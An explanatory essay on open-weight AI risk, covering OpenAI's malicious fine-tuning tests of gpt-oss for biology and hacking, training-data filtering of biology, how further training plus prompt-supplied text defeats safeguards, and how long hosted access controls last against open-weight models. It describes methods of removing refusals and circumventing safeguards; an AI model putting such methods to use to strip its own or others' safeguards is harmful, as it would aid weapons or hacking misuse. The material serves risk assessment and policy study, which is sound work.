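OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

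For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, which was available only as a hosted service and which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how related to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
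| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
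| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Refusal rates can be misleading. On the written questions, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its gain on harder ones was within the margin of error. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. That many failed attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

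OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the published gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the added risk small and published the weights.

### How far to trust the result

OpenAI was testing a product that it wanted to release. Outsiders can repeat the test on the published weights, but few have training methods as good as OpenAI's.

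A test like this also shows only how dangerous the testers managed to make the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about their own attacks, and it applies equally to OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also gave the model only basic tools.

The team compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, so the error is on the cautious side.

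The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. In SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness in judging each release by how much it adds, because small increases can add up to a dangerous total. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and the best open-weight model scores 80. If each new release scores three points more than the last, the seventh reaches 101. A developer therefore also has to consider the total level of risk.

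OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of the training text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have made little difference.

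O'Brien and colleagues criticise AI companies, including OpenAI, for mentioning such filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Wallace and colleagues report roughly how much was removed and the comparison with o4-mini, but don't name the datasets.

### Removing the biology before training

O'Brien and colleagues removed far more text from the training data. Safeguards added after training tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and researchers in earlier studies could usually undo them within several hundred steps of further training. If the dangerous text was never in the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

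The filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A simple search then looked for those terms in the training text. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training text, stayed in without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, read the rest and judged whether each document was dangerous or ordinary biology.

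The team used a strict and a looser version of the filter. The strict version discarded every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final stage. The looser version filtered the main text in the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions therefore discarded a good deal of harmless science. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

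Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek R1. The team compared these models with one of the same design trained on unfiltered text.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with an existing multiple-choice test on weapons-related biology, whose questions are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, when random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' scores on general knowledge and common sense.

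The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering still worked after up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, while the best safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtering also remained effective after further training on unrelated text. This is useful because companies often adapt open-weight models for innocent purposes, which can accidentally undo other safeguards.

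The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, since the harmless test and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. They don't know how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, so removing examples doesn't take the ability away. Filtering would probably also work badly for hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

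### Information supplied in the prompt

The main weakness of the method is that a filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself.

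O'Brien and colleagues think this may add little danger, because someone who can find the text could read it without the model's help. That argument is convincing when a single summary contains the answer, but less so when a novice needs dozens of papers explained and combined, which the test did not measure.

The researchers added a second safeguard to some filtered models by training them to scramble their internal processing of dangerous subjects. These models could no longer use the summaries. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and put information in the prompt.

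For a hosted service, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted customers, as a form of vetted access. An ordinary customer who tricked the model into answering still wouldn't get the material, because the model wasn't trained on it. With published weights, the developer can't control what text people give their own copies.

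The experiment does not show whether filtering would work as well in a model a hundred times larger, which might infer the missing facts from the remaining data. Filtering also affects only the developer's own models, so if one laboratory filters biology out of its training data and another publishes an equally able model trained with it, an attacker will choose the second.

### What open-weight models could do in 2026

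The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in hacking tests have since shrunk in other open-weight models. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported on a new Moonshot model. One test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven. It produced the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

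The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. It is still a large change from gpt-oss, which a year earlier could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints, although those attacks used different networks.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the agencies published their findings, so it could still have filtered requests on its own computers. A hosted model can therefore lack effective output-side controls. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights.

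Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic tested it on the same Chrome flaws, and that it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to it.

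Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and this was only one test. Broader measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier.

### How long a hosted control lasts

These results support an argument against relying on hosted services to contain dangerous abilities. Suppose a hosted model gains such an ability on 1 January, and its provider withholds it from everyone except vetted customers. On 1 May, another developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same. From then on, anyone who can run the new model can use the ability without the provider's restrictions. The provider's control has delayed access by four months at most, and by less if false accounts, stolen keys or a competitor with weaker filters gave people access sooner.

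The strength of the argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the leading hosted model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the hosted one, rather than close enough that the difference is uncertain.

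AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated networks, which require longer planning, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar comparison of general ability in December, using another index.

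| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day for the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

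How far open-weight models trail hosted ones on release day understates how long many abilities stay exclusive to hosted services. Suppose hosted models score 100 in January, 110 in March and 120 in May, while open-weight models score 100 in March and 120 in July. Each open-weight model is two months behind when it comes out, but an ability that requires a score of 110 is available only through hosted services for four months, from March to July.

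The measurements may also make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, which may run the models badly.

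It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the general gap had widened slightly by the spring. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, from six to ten months for much of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November, reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. It cites tighter American rules on renting advanced chips and better defences against distillation.

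If Chinese laboratories improve their open-weight models by copying Claude through false accounts, stopping the copying would lengthen the lag between hosted and open-weight models. The hosted provider's other controls would then last longer. The size of this effect is unknown.

Even a short lag can help if people use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Four months may be enough for a software company to fix a flaw, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years will still be running the old version. AISI also warns against applying its hacking figures to other fields, so they can't be used to estimate how long a limit on biological advice would last.

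### Who would switch to an open-weight model

The argument assumes that people will move to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough. Some will, but others may not have the hardware or may not bother.

Let *g* be the lag in months, *T* the period of interest, and *s* the share of the harm that comes from people who would switch immediately. Assume that the hosted control works perfectly and that, without it, the harm would be the same every month. The control prevents all the harm for *g* months and a share 1 − *s* of it afterwards, which adds up to *g* + (1 − *s*)(*T* − *g*) months' worth. Over two years, the results are:

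| Share of harm from people who would switch | Months of harm prevented, 4-month lag | Months of harm prevented, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 22 | 22.3 |

The lag sets the limit only in the top row. Biological weapons probably belong near that row, because a few determined people could do most of the damage. Sexualised pictures of classmates or colleagues belong nearer the bottom, because many of the people who asked Grok for such images on X would not have set up their own model to make them.

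Many people lack the hardware to run the strongest models at home. The *Deep Ignorance* models would fit on a laptop, but the full DeepSeek R1 would not. People can rent large computers, but that makes sense only for heavy use. If a suitable machine cost $20 an hour (an invented price), renting it for a month would cost $14,400. AISI estimates that one of its long network attacks, which used 100 million tokens, would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's own prices. A month's rent would pay for about 12,000 such attacks.

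Most people who want an open-weight model will therefore use a host. Those who run their own copy are likely to use it very heavily, have confidential data or have something to hide. Hospitals and criminals may both have good reasons to pay the $14,400 rent, and a well-funded gang could afford it.

The big American services are no longer cheaper, though. AISI estimated that the same 100-million-token attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, again at the developers' advertised prices. Open-weight models have also become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. As the practical difference shrinks, more people will have a reason to switch, even if they don't want to avoid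 safeguards.

If users switch to a hosting company, it can filter their requests, but it may not. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without using the developers' own services, and safeguards hardly hindered the tests. AISI doesn't say whether anyone had added a filter that could have stopped the tasks.

Filtering by the largest hosts would not stop someone who rents a computer or finds a less careful host, but it would lower the share of harm that moves to open-weight models. In the two-year example with a four-month lag, cutting that share from 50% to 20% would raise the harm prevented from 14 months' worth to 20. Lengthening the lag to seven months instead would raise it only to 15.5. For harms that many casual users cause, persuading hosts to filter could therefore prevent more harm than delaying the next open-weight model.
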